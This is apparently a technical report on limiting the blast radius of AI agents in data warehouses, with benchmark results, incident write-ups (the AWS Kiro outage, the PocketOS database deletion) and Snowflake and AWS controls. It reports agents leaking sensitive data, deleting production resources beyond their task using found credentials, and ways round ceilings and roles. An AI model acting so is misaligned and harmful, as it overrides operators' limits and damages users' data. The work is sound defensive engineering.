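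| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 47% | 65% | 76% |

Snowflake-R1-7b is a small model that specialises in writing SQL. Its violation rates match or exceed the share of requests it should have refused, which suggests it refused almost nothing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, but they too broke more rules on the harder databases.

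A real warehouse would block a query on a forbidden column, so these violations wouldn't necessarily expose any data. The test measures how reliably a model follows a written access rule. The retailer would rely on the model to follow any rule that its warehouse can't enforce, such as using pay data only for budgeting.

Hiding the forbidden columns from the model had mixed results on BIRD. Violation rates fell for several weaker models, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. That model more often wrote a query from the columns it could see when it should have refused. Such a query may expose no forbidden data, but it answers a different question from the one the user asked.

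Training one small SQL model on examples of correct refusals cut its violations on Spider from 50.4% to 5.6%, but the model then refused 20.4% of all requests even though it had permission to answer them.

### When only the context forbids sharing

Most norms about disclosure aren't in any prompt. For example, a new recruiter is expected to leave an applicant's medical history out of a scheduling email without being told in writing. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to test whether agents could infer such norms at work. Each of its 125 cases has a sender, a recipient and a task. While doing the task, the agent can find four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that they shouldn't see. A language model simulates the company's email, chat and other tools.

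Across nine models, agents disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53.1% of the information the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93.0% and disclosed something sensitive in 27.8% of cases. Agents that passed on more of the needed information also tended to leak more.

Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information helped a little, lowering its violation rate to 21.3%, but it then conveyed only 81.0% of the necessary content. A prompt that made it consider the sender, the recipient and each item separately gave a similar violation rate and lost less of the necessary content. Pressure from users had a stronger effect than either prompt. Violations nearly doubled when users stressed that the task was important and listed sources to consult, even though they hadn't asked for anything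 sensitive.

Newer models still make this mistake. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 workplace and consumer applications. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email updating an engineering manager on job candidates' progress. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the candidates' files and included a note that one of them had disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour. The manager was entitled to know the candidates' progress but not to see the background check.

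Of the 12 agents, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code leaked protected information least often, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework leaked it most often, in 94.4%. All 12 completed more than 93% of the tasks, so completion rates did not indicate how often an agent would leak. The software around the model also affected the leak rate. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent framework.

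These rates are much higher than a company should expect in daily use. Guo and colleagues reworded the tasks to make agents more likely to disclose too much, for example by asking for a complete account in the source's own words. They then kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The agents also never saw the rules that a language model used to judge them. However, a person who reviewed a sample of those rules agreed with 94.3% of the decisions to protect an item. The test is best for comparing agents and finding which information they protect poorly.

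On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They also protected medical records better than general personal information. Models seem to recognise data that is sensitive almost everywhere more reliably than data that is sensitive only in a particular setting. The retailer's agent might therefore withhold a shoe specialist's diagnosis but still mention the dates of their absence.

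One successful run is also weak evidence that an agent will handle the same task properly next time. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first attempt, but when given five attempts, it leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks.

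## Blast radius and agents that run all the time

Even the most careful models in these experiments made some mistakes. How much damage a mistake does depends largely on the agent's blast radius.

### What an agent can reach

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorization. A role's list of grants covers only part of that, because the agent may also call programs that have their own privileges and may find passwords or access tokens that open other accounts. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes credentials among the nine kinds of resource that an agent's tools can affect, alongside files, code repositories and cloud services.

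An administrator can work out the full set in rounds. Start with *R*₀, the privileges of the session's roles. In each round, add the privileges of every program the agent can now call and every credential it can now read:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ P(programs callable with *R*ₖ) ∪ P(credentials readable with *R*ₖ)

The set is complete when a round adds nothing new. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agent security, describes a similar method that maps permissions as a graph and counts every resource the agent can reach.

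At the retailer, ANALYST can read 300 tables and delete nothing. Suppose one of those tables is a log from the program that loads new data each night. Also suppose the log contains the password for an account named LOADER, which can delete 60 tables. An agent that can run code could read the password, log in as LOADER and delete the sales records. An administrator who checked only ANALYST's grants would see no permission to delete anything. If the agent had only a read-only SQL tool, it couldn't log in as LOADER, but it could still print the password in an answer.

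This method gives an upper limit because a program gives its caller only what its code allows, such as the department averages from the pay procedure, whereas a password usually gives its holder everything the account can do.

Jarmak lists other indirect routes. An agent that can't delete a backup may be able to take on a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that protects the backup, or ask a helper service with wider access to delete it. An inventory of only the tools named in the agent's prompt would miss all of these. Jarmak also points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce the blast radius, because the agent can still do everything it could before.

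### Weighting by harm

Two agents that can each reach 300 tables could do very different amounts of damage. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore has the company give each resource a weight between 0 and 1, and sets separate limits on data sensitivity and irreversible effects.

A simple version uses two numbers for each operation *o*. Let *h*(*o*) be the harm it would do, from 0 to 1, and *u*(*o*) the share of that harm that nobody could undo. For a read, the harm depends mostly on how sensitive the data is. The weighted blast radius is the sum over everything in reach:

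*B* = Σ *h*(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

Suppose the retailer counts only reads and sets *h* at 1 for each of the 9 tables with pay or health data and at 0.01 for each of the other 291. Nobody can undo a read, so *u* is 1 throughout. The total is 9 × 1 + 291 × 0.01 = 11.91. The 9 sensitive tables are 3% of the tables but 76% of the weighted blast radius. Removing the agent's access to them would reduce the total far more than removing its access to the other 279 tables it doesn't need, which would cut it by only 23%.

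The damage from deletion depends much more on *u*. If the retailer keeps a backup of its sales records that the agent can't change or delete, recovering from the loss of the originals might take a morning's work. If the only backup is stored with the originals under the same permissions, the agent can destroy both, and *u* is close to 1.

The weights are judgements, and adding them up assumes that each operation does harm separately. Muruaga's counterexample is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. Each permission may be reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent send the documents to a stranger. An administrator who weighs permissions one at a time would underestimate the danger of that pair.

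### Worst damage and expected damage

The weighted total describes the worst case, in which everything within reach goes wrong. Most mistakes do much less damage. Tang and colleagues, in a 2026 study cited by Jarmak, analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. In 90.5% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what the user wanted, it wasted effort and lost the user's trust but did no irreversible harm. The study covers only problems that users noticed and corrected, so it doesn't measure harm that went unnoticed.

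Expected damage is the average over a period. If an agent performs *n* operations a year, each with probability *p* of going wrong, and a mistake does average damage *d*, then:

Expected damage per year = *n* × *p* × *d*

The role limits which mistakes are possible and therefore how large *d* can be. The amount of activity determines *n*.

Suppose that one in 100,000 queries run under ANALYST wrongly reads a table with pay or health data. This rate is invented and is the same for people and agents. The example also assumes that queries are independent, so one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. An analyst runs 10,000 queries a year at 40 a day for 250 working days, while an agent runs 730,000 at 2,000 a day, every day.

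To get through the year without a wrongful read, every query has to go right. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Who runs the queries | Queries a year | Expected wrongful reads | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst under ANALYST | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Agent under ANALYST | 730,000 | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| Agent under SALES_AGENT, with 12 sales tables | 730,000 | 0 | 0% |

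The analyst would probably go years without a wrongful read, while the agent would average one every seven weeks. The worst case is the same for both because both can reach the same 9 tables. Under SALES_AGENT, the agent can't reach those tables, so the number of queries no longer matters for this kind of mistake, provided the agent has no other route to the data. It could still get the sales figures wrong in any of its 730,000 queries.

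At this volume, better models reduce the risk less than one might expect. An agent with one-tenth the analyst's error rate would still have a 52% chance of at least one wrongful read in a year. To match the analyst's 9.5% risk, the agent would need an error rate of one in 7.3 million, 73 times lower than the analyst's.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the mistakes are independent. If a misleading table name leads the agent to the pay data once, it will probably do so again when a similar question arrives. If the mistakes come in batches of 10, the expected number is still 7.3 a year, but the chance of at least one in a year falls from 99.9% to 52%. The retailer would then have more years without a wrongful read, but at least 10 in each of the others.

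Real error rates are hard to find. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collected 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. These cases show that such accidents happen, but calculating a rate would also require the far larger number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### What continuous running adds

An agent that runs all the time makes more queries than one that someone calls now and then, but that is only part of the difference. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an agent as always-on if information saved from earlier sessions affects what it does now, regardless of how often it runs. A nightly agent that starts from nothing each time would not qualify, even though it is always-on in the ordinary sense that it runs without a person starting it. Keeping information between sessions and running unattended both affect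 how much damage an agent can do, and many agents do both.

**Standing access** is access that stays in force whether or not a task currently needs it. The retailer's analysts have it too, but they are at work for about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while an always-on agent can use its access at any hour. Ding and colleagues warn that a saved credential can keep working long after the user meant it to lapse. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw (2026)*, on the security of a popular open-source agent, adds that stored secrets and a permanent network connection make ordinary software flaws more serious. Someone who finds an unprotected way in can immediately make the agent act on anything it can access.

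If the retailer's agent starts reading the wrong tables at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it will run about 5,250 more queries in between. People currently do most of the correcting. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of the visible resolutions needed an explicit correction from the user.

Checking each morning that the nightly report has arrived would not replace the observer. Jarmak describes an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted risks in 328 workplace tasks and had various agents attempt them, for a total of 6,560 runs. The agents acted unsafely in 68.0% of all runs, and in 66.2% of all runs they acted unsafely and completed the task. So about 97% of the unsafe runs would have looked like successes to someone who checked only whether the work was finished. Because the risks were planted, a company should expect much lower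 rates in ordinary work.

A company can run an agent at night and still leave the decisions to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team behind Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent wrote a diagnosis and a recommendation within 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. That limits what the agent can break but does less to prevent disclosure, since, as Jarmak notes, anything an agent can read may also appear in its output.

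An agent that reads every new customer review is more likely to encounter a prompt injection than one an analyst uses to read a few reviews a month. PromptArmor showed in 2026 that injected text could make Cortex Code use its existing access to steal and delete data. The risk is also greater than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile review independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

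Saved information makes this worse. Ding and colleagues point out that hostile text can enter an agent's memory during one ordinary session and take effect much later, after the attacker has left. If the retailer's agent saved a note from a hostile review, deleting the review wouldn't remove the note.

The effect of the injection still depends on the blast radius. Muruaga argues that an agent with no way to send messages outside the company can't be made to send documents there, whatever text it reads. This is true of direct sending, but a person or another program might pass on what the agent writes.

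An always-on agent often sends its results to other systems because nobody is watching a screen for them. IDSA warns that when outside tools receive a Snowflake agent's answers through MCP, data can leave the warehouse for places with weaker access controls. Suppose the retailer's agent posts a nightly summary in a chat channel for 30 store managers, and one summary includes salaries. The administrator can remove the agent's access to the pay tables the next morning, but the figures will remain in the channel, in the managers' email notifications and in any program that copies the channel, where the warehouse's masking rules don't apply.

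### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

Two well-documented incidents show how much damage an agent with broad permissions can do with a single wrong decision. Neither agent seems to have run continuously, so the incidents are better evidence of what an agent can damage than of how often it will do so.

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, stopped working in one region. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that the interruption lasted 13 hours, and attributed it to Kiro, an AI coding tool. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

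Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions, much as under caller's rights. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally have required for the changes.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It called the cause user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, with no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts.

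The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed, and the Financial Times had printed Amazon's explanation about permissions. The sharpest factual dispute was over a second outage. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

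If the Financial Times's sources are right, the outage had at least two causes. The role permitted the deletion, and Kiro chose to delete. If the role had lacked that permission, AWS would have refused the request. The excess permission would also have stayed unused, as most do, if Kiro had chosen differently. The outage can therefore be both "user error" and "agent error". Amazon has a good case that people were responsible, since they set up the role and let the tool run, but that doesn't make the tool's choice sensible.

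Amazon's comparison with other tools is correct about what the role allowed, because a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the service might have looked for a smaller repair. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the article gives no figures to compare.

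A role without permission to delete that environment would have prevented the outage, whoever used it. It is less clear whether such a role would have suited the job, because the public accounts don't list the role's permissions or say exactly what the engineers had asked Kiro to do. If their work required them to rebuild environments, even a well-fitted role would have included deletion, and the only safeguard would have been a second person's approval. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that at least some of the access was unnecessary. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production systems, meaning those that customers use.

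A similar argument followed in March 2026, after a series of outages in Amazon's online shop. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that an internal briefing note listed a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of the incidents. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI and that AI had not caused it, but acknowledged that its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have".

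### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

About 30 hours after the deletion, the company's founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent used it to delete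 a volume that held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds, so someone watching would have had little time to stop it.

The agent could therefore reach much more than its assignment covered. PocketOS had given it a task in staging, but limiting the agent's own role to staging wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent didn't use that role. In the earlier calculation, the damage came from the first round, when a credential the agent could read added everything in the Railway account to what it could reach.

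Written rules didn't stop the agent either. Crane said its instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. When he asked why it had acted, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, and Jarmak cautions that an agent's report about itself is not an independent measurement.

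#### What a narrower token would have prevented

Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, partly disagreed, saying that the company already offered tokens for a single workspace or project and that customers could limit a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

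A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume. But Crane wanted the token for managing domains, presumably those of the live service, which would have required access to production. None of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists is limited to one type of operation. Railway did have a way to grant more detailed permissions, but had designed it for third-party apps. So the narrowest ordinary token that suited Crane's purpose might still have allowed the deletion. A token that could only change domains would have prevented it, as would keeping the token somewhere the agent couldn't read.

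#### Whether PocketOS got its data back

Early and later accounts differ. When Crane wrote his post, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. He said Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so they were lost with the data. Techzine likewise reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. Jarmak, describing what appears to be the same incident, wrote as late as August that the backups were unrecoverable.

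Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data", and explained that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quoted Railway's chief executive saying the company had restored the data, and Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reported that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Since both sides agree, the reports of permanent loss are almost certainly out of date.

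The deletion caused harm despite the recovery. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. But the lasting damage was much smaller than it first seemed, because the token didn't give access to one set of copies.

#### Who made the error

The agent, Railway and PocketOS all contributed to the loss. The agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to touch. Railway issued a token that could do more than its user realised, and its API carried out the deletion at once. PocketOS left the token in a file that the agent could read, although Crane said he would never have stored it had he known what it could do. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, called the incident an "access control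 failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy".

A similar accident eleven days earlier helps separate Railway's part in the data loss from the agent's. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer wrote that they had tried to remove one of two conflicting volumes and deleted the one with their production data. They used the same command as the PocketOS agent and did not mention an AI tool. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they made it through the dashboard.

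After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. A token for the whole account can still reach every volume, so the blast radius includes as many operations as before. But a deletion by a person or an agent now does less lasting harm if someone notices it within two days. If an agent runs unwatched over a long weekend, the delay could expire before anyone notices.

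## Fitting a role to the agent's work

Railway's 48-hour delay limits the harm after an agent has deleted something. A company can also act earlier by removing permissions the agent's work doesn't need. For the retailer, that means replacing ANALYST, which can read 300 tables, with a role that can read 12.

### Building the role

An administrator could start from the questions people ask the sales agent and work out which tables each one requires.

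| Question | Tables it adds to the list | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Which products sell best? | Orders, products, product categories, calendar | Read |
| How do stores and regions compare? | Stores, regions | Read |
| What do customers send back, and why? | Returns, return reasons | Read |
| Did a store run out of stock? | Stock levels | Read |
| Did a new price or a promotion affect sales? | Prices, promotions | Read |
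| What do customers complain about? | Reviews | Read |

The agent needs 12 tables to answer these questions, and it only needs to read them. AWS recommends designing an agent's permissions around both its intended use and the damage it could do outside that use. Suppose a thirteenth table, of customers' home addresses, would help with a question about delivery areas that comes up twice a year. The retailer could reasonably not give the agent access to it and have an analyst answer that question.

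AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* advises starting with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. In Snowflake, the grants would look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE sales_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON DATABASE retail TO ROLE sales_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA retail.sales TO ROLE sales_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE retail.sales.orders TO ROLE sales_agent;
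-- eleven more lines like the last one, one per table
GRANT USAGE ON WAREHOUSE agent_wh TO ROLE sales_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON AGENT retail.sales.sales_helper TO ROLE sales_agent;
```

Granting a role access to each table by name is slower than granting it access to the whole schema, but the role can't reach tables added later until an administrator grants access to them.

The role also needs access to the Cortex Agents feature. Snowflake offers a narrow grant for this, CORTEX_AGENT_USER, and a broad one, CORTEX_USER, which also covers its other AI features. Every role already has CORTEX_USER through PUBLIC, so adding CORTEX_AGENT_USER changes nothing until an administrator revokes CORTEX_USER. The narrow grant excludes Cortex Analyst, so an agent with that tool needs another grant.

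The new role can read only the 12 tables the agent needs, down from 300. This removes access to 288 tables (96%), including all 9 with pay or health data. With the harm weights used earlier, the blast radius for reads falls by 99%, from 11.91 to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12.

Before switching over, the administrator should test questions that ought to fail as well as those that ought to work. A question about average sales by region should return an answer, and one about average pay should produce an error. If an ordinary sales question fails, the error shows which table the agent tried to read, but the agent may not have had a good reason to read it. AWS says it is a common mistake to widen an agent's permissions after each access error without checking whether the attempt was legitimate. In an example Microsoft describes, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because doing so is quick, then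 asks the agent to fix the problems it finds. The agent now needs write access, and the team grants more than it meant to instead of redesigning the role.

Once the agent is running, its logs show which tables it uses. Snowflake's release note *Jul 27, 2026* (2026) announced a query history column that shows what type of agent directly ran each query and is empty if no agent did. A separate record of table access lists the agents involved in order, from the nearest one to the one at the top of the chain. The administrator can use these records to separate the agent's reads from those an analyst ran by hand, even when both used the same account. On AWS, IAM Access Analyzer drafts a narrower policy from the logged activity.

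Logs are more useful for deciding which privileges to remove than which to grant. If the retailer based the role on a month of activity under ANALYST, and the agent had joined sales to a health table that month, the log would show the health table as one the agent uses. A log from June would not include a table needed only for the January sales. Someone who knows the business therefore has to review the list of tables taken from the log.

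AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter. Microsoft also recommends a review whenever the workflow changes materially, and a shutdown procedure that invalidates the agent's credentials and tokens, which it suggests practising. Deleting the agent but leaving its account and role in place would create another ownerless account like those Veza counted.

### When broader roles stay active

The administrator's work has so far made no difference to an analyst who calls the agent, because Cortex Agents run under the caller's roles. Granting SALES_AGENT to the analyst doesn't help either. Its 12 tables are already among the 340 that ANALYST and YEAR_END cover together, so the agent can still reach all 340 unless the analyst switches the other roles off before asking about shoes, which few people would do every day.

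The union of privileges can also grow during a session. According to Snowflake's *USE SECONDARY ROLES*, a session with all secondary roles switched on re-evaluates the set of roles at every statement. If an administrator grants the analyst a new role at noon, an agent that started work at 11:50 can use it in its next query.

Another option is to give the agent its own account. Snowflake has a user type, SERVICE_AGENT, for agents that act under their own authority. The retailer could create a user of this type with SALES_AGENT as its default role and an explicitly empty list of secondary roles, then have its sales app call the agent through that account. The agent would have access to the same 12 tables whoever was asking, plus anything the retailer had granted to PUBLIC. As before, this suits only data that every caller may see.

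### Privilege ceilings

The other way is to keep the caller's roles and limit what an agent can do with them. A privilege ceiling can remove privileges from an agent's session but never add any. Snowflake calls its version Restricted Session Scope. Snowflake's *Sep 3, 2026* (2026) announced that ceilings set by administrators were generally available, meaning ready for production use. Ceilings that users set for their own chats in CoCo, the company's coding agent, followed on 14 September.

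Write *C*₁ to *C*ₙ for the sets of privileges that the active ceilings allow. The agent's effective privileges are:

Effective = P(session) ∩ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the agent can use a privilege only if the session's roles include it and every ceiling allows it. Adding a role can only add to P(session), but it can't restore a privilege that a ceiling removes. An administrator can therefore apply a ceiling without first finding and repairing every broad role.

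Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes three ways to apply a restricted scope. An administrator can attach it to the whole account or to particular users. A user can restrict a single chat, for example to reading only. An application can also attach a scope to the access token it obtains for an agent, which then covers every session opened with that token.

Suppose the retailer's 12 sales tables are the only ones in a schema named RETAIL.SALES, where the agent is also stored. A ceiling for an analyst could look like this:

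```sql
CREATE RESTRICTED SESSION SCOPE retail.governance.sales_only AS $$
privilege_scopes:
  allowed_privileges:
    - privileges: [data read]
      schemas: [RETAIL.SALES]
    - privileges: [usage]
      object_types: [agent]
      schemas: [RETAIL.SALES]
$$;

CREATE SESSION POLICY retail.governance.analyst_policy
  AGENT_RESTRICTED_SESSION_SCOPE = 'RETAIL.GOVERNANCE.SALES_ONLY';

ALTER USER analyst_1 SET SESSION POLICY retail.governance.analyst_policy;
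```

The first statement defines the ceiling, which allows reading data in the sales schema and using the agents stored there. Snowflake always allows the use of computing clusters but denies anything else the definition leaves out, so the agent can't write data, run stored procedures or grant privileges. The second statement puts the ceiling into a session policy, a set of rules for a user's sessions, and the third attaches that policy to one analyst.

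The analyst's roles can read 340 tables. The ceiling allows 12 tables, all among those 340, so the agent can read all 12. If the retailer applied the same ceiling to a store manager whose roles cover 20 tables, 8 of them in the sales schema, the manager's agent could read only those 8. The table traces four individual requests.

| Request | Do the roles allow it? | Does the ceiling allow it? | Result |
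|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's agent reads March orders | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| The analyst's agent reads the pay table | Yes | No | Fails |
| The manager's agent reads a sales table outside the manager's 20 | No | Yes | Fails |
| The analyst reads the pay table by typing SQL | Yes | Not in force | Runs |

The last row shows the main advantage. The analyst can still do a salary review by hand under the usual roles, and the retailer hasn't had to get anyone to agree to a narrower ANALYST role. The ceiling should also cover scheduled runs that start under the analyst's broad default roles, since Snowflake applies the policy whatever client the agent uses.

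Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope is Now Generally Available*, a post on the blog of the Japanese consultancy Classmethod, tested the feature the day after its release. Kawabata gave a test role permission to write to both a mock production database and a sandbox, a separate database for experiments, then set a ceiling that allowed reading everywhere but writing only in the sandbox. Kawabata ran the same SQL twice as the same user under the same role, once through CoCo and once from a worksheet, where a person types queries directly.

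| Operation | Through CoCo | From a worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Read the production table | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Add a row to the production table | Failed | Succeeded |
| Create a table in production | Failed | Succeeded |
| Add a row in the sandbox | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Create a table in the sandbox | Failed | Succeeded |

The sandbox failure was an unexpected result of the configuration, not a fault. In Snowflake's terms, "data write" means changing the rows of existing tables, while creating a table falls under "object management". After Kawabata added the object management permission for the sandbox, the agent could create tables there but still couldn't touch production.

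Kawabata also told CoCo to switch to several other roles, including the top administrative one, and approved every confirmation box. Every attempt failed because role switching was disabled in the ceiling. Even if a prompt injection triggers such a request, a person who clicks "allow" out of habit can't undo the limit.

Snowflake describes a ready-made ceiling for AI work as permitting user-defined functions, which are small custom calculations, but the definition at the end of the same page doesn't include them. These functions failed in Kawabata's test. The test covered one account and one client, but it suggests that administrators should try a ceiling out before relying on the documentation.

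### How Snowflake detects an agent

An administrator's ceiling applies only while Snowflake classifies an agent as active, based on how the session connects. Snowflake's own agents count automatically, as does anything that connects through an MCP server it manages. So does every session of a SERVICE_AGENT user. An outside agent that logs in through OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another, counts only if the administrator marks the connection as belonging to an agent or the application requests a token that identifies an agent.

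Snowflake doesn't detect an outside agent that logs in like an ordinary program. Suppose one of the retailer's analysts writes a script that connects a language model to the warehouse with the analyst's own key pair. Snowflake would apply the analyst's privileges on all 340 tables, with no added limit. The queries wouldn't reveal the agent, because Snowflake doesn't check their content or speed for signs of one.

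So the ceiling is most dependable for agents the company has set up officially, and it doesn't cover the ones employees set up for themselves as experiments. The retailer could narrow this gap by restricting which login methods its analysts may use, but that would also affect their other scripts.

### Four ways to get a ceiling wrong

A read-only ceiling for the whole account is the easiest to apply, because Snowflake supplies it ready-made and an administrator can attach it in two lines. It stops agents from directly adding, changing or deleting anything, which would have helped in an accident like the one at PocketOS. But an analyst's agent could still read all 340 tables, including the 9 with pay or health data. The weighted blast radius for reads under ANALYST alone would stay at 11.91.

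The read-only ceiling might not even prevent deletions. An agent able to run code could still find LOADER's password in the log, as in the earlier example, and use it to open an ordinary session as LOADER. Snowflake would probably not detect an agent in that session, so the ceiling wouldn't apply. A ceiling that limited the agent to the sales schema would have kept it from reading the log.

Programs with owner's rights cause a second difficulty because they run with their owner's privileges instead of the agent's. Snowflake has another ready-made ceiling, SNOWFLAKE$DATA_READ_PROGRAM_USAGE, which limits agents to reading data and running programs such as stored procedures. Snowflake warns that the read-only restriction doesn't cover what an owner's-rights procedure does. If the retailer has such a procedure that deletes orders more than seven years old, an agent under this ceiling could call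 it and delete those orders. Snowflake left stored procedures out of its ceiling for AI work for this reason.

That ceiling does include search services, which also run with their owner's rights and were the source of the leaked salaries in Cyera's test. It limits which services the agent may call, but each service would presumably still read with its owner's access, so the retailer should check what a service indexes before allowing it.

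A third mistake comes from having two policies. In Snowflake, a user's own session policy completely replaces the account-wide one. Suppose the retailer has an account-wide ceiling, but somebody gave one senior analyst a personal policy with a shorter idle timeout and no ceiling. The analyst's agent then runs without a ceiling, although the account's settings look correct. An administrator can find such cases by listing the users who have their own policies, or by checking from inside an agent's session which ceilings are active. Kawabata didn't test this combination because changing the account-wide policy would have affected colleagues.

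Blocking a role in a ceiling can also be misleading, because the agent may keep that role's access through another role. Snowflake matches blocked roles by exact name and doesn't check whether other roles contain them. If the retailer blocks HR_READER, the agent can't switch to that role or use it as a secondary one. But ANALYST contains HR_READER, so a session under ANALYST keeps HR_READER's access to the pay tables. To remove that access, the administrator would have to block ANALYST as well, allow only named roles, or limit the data itself, as in the sales ceiling.

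Once a correctly applied ceiling is active, nothing inside the session can loosen or remove it, which makes it hard for the agent to escape. An administrator can change its definition from a session the ceiling doesn't control, and Snowflake says the change takes effect at the next request, even in open sessions. In September Kawabata had found that changes didn't reach open conversations, so it is still safer to check changes in a new one.

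Ceilings that users set for themselves are weaker, because a user can't relax the ceiling during a chat but can start a new chat without it. They help only analysts who are careful enough to want protection from an agent's mistakes.

### Permission boundaries at AWS

AWS had a similar mechanism, the permissions boundary, long before agents became common. *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines it as a policy that sets the maximum permissions a user or role can have. In its example, a user named Shirley has a boundary that allows only file storage, monitoring and virtual servers. If somebody then gives Shirley permission only to create user accounts, she can do nothing, because creating accounts is outside the boundary and the boundary itself grants no permissions.

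AWS recommends a permissions boundary on every agent's role, because the boundary still limits the role if someone later widens its ordinary policy, by mistake or to get past an error. A boundary can even protect against an agent that may edit policies, provided the boundary also stops the agent from editing the boundary itself.

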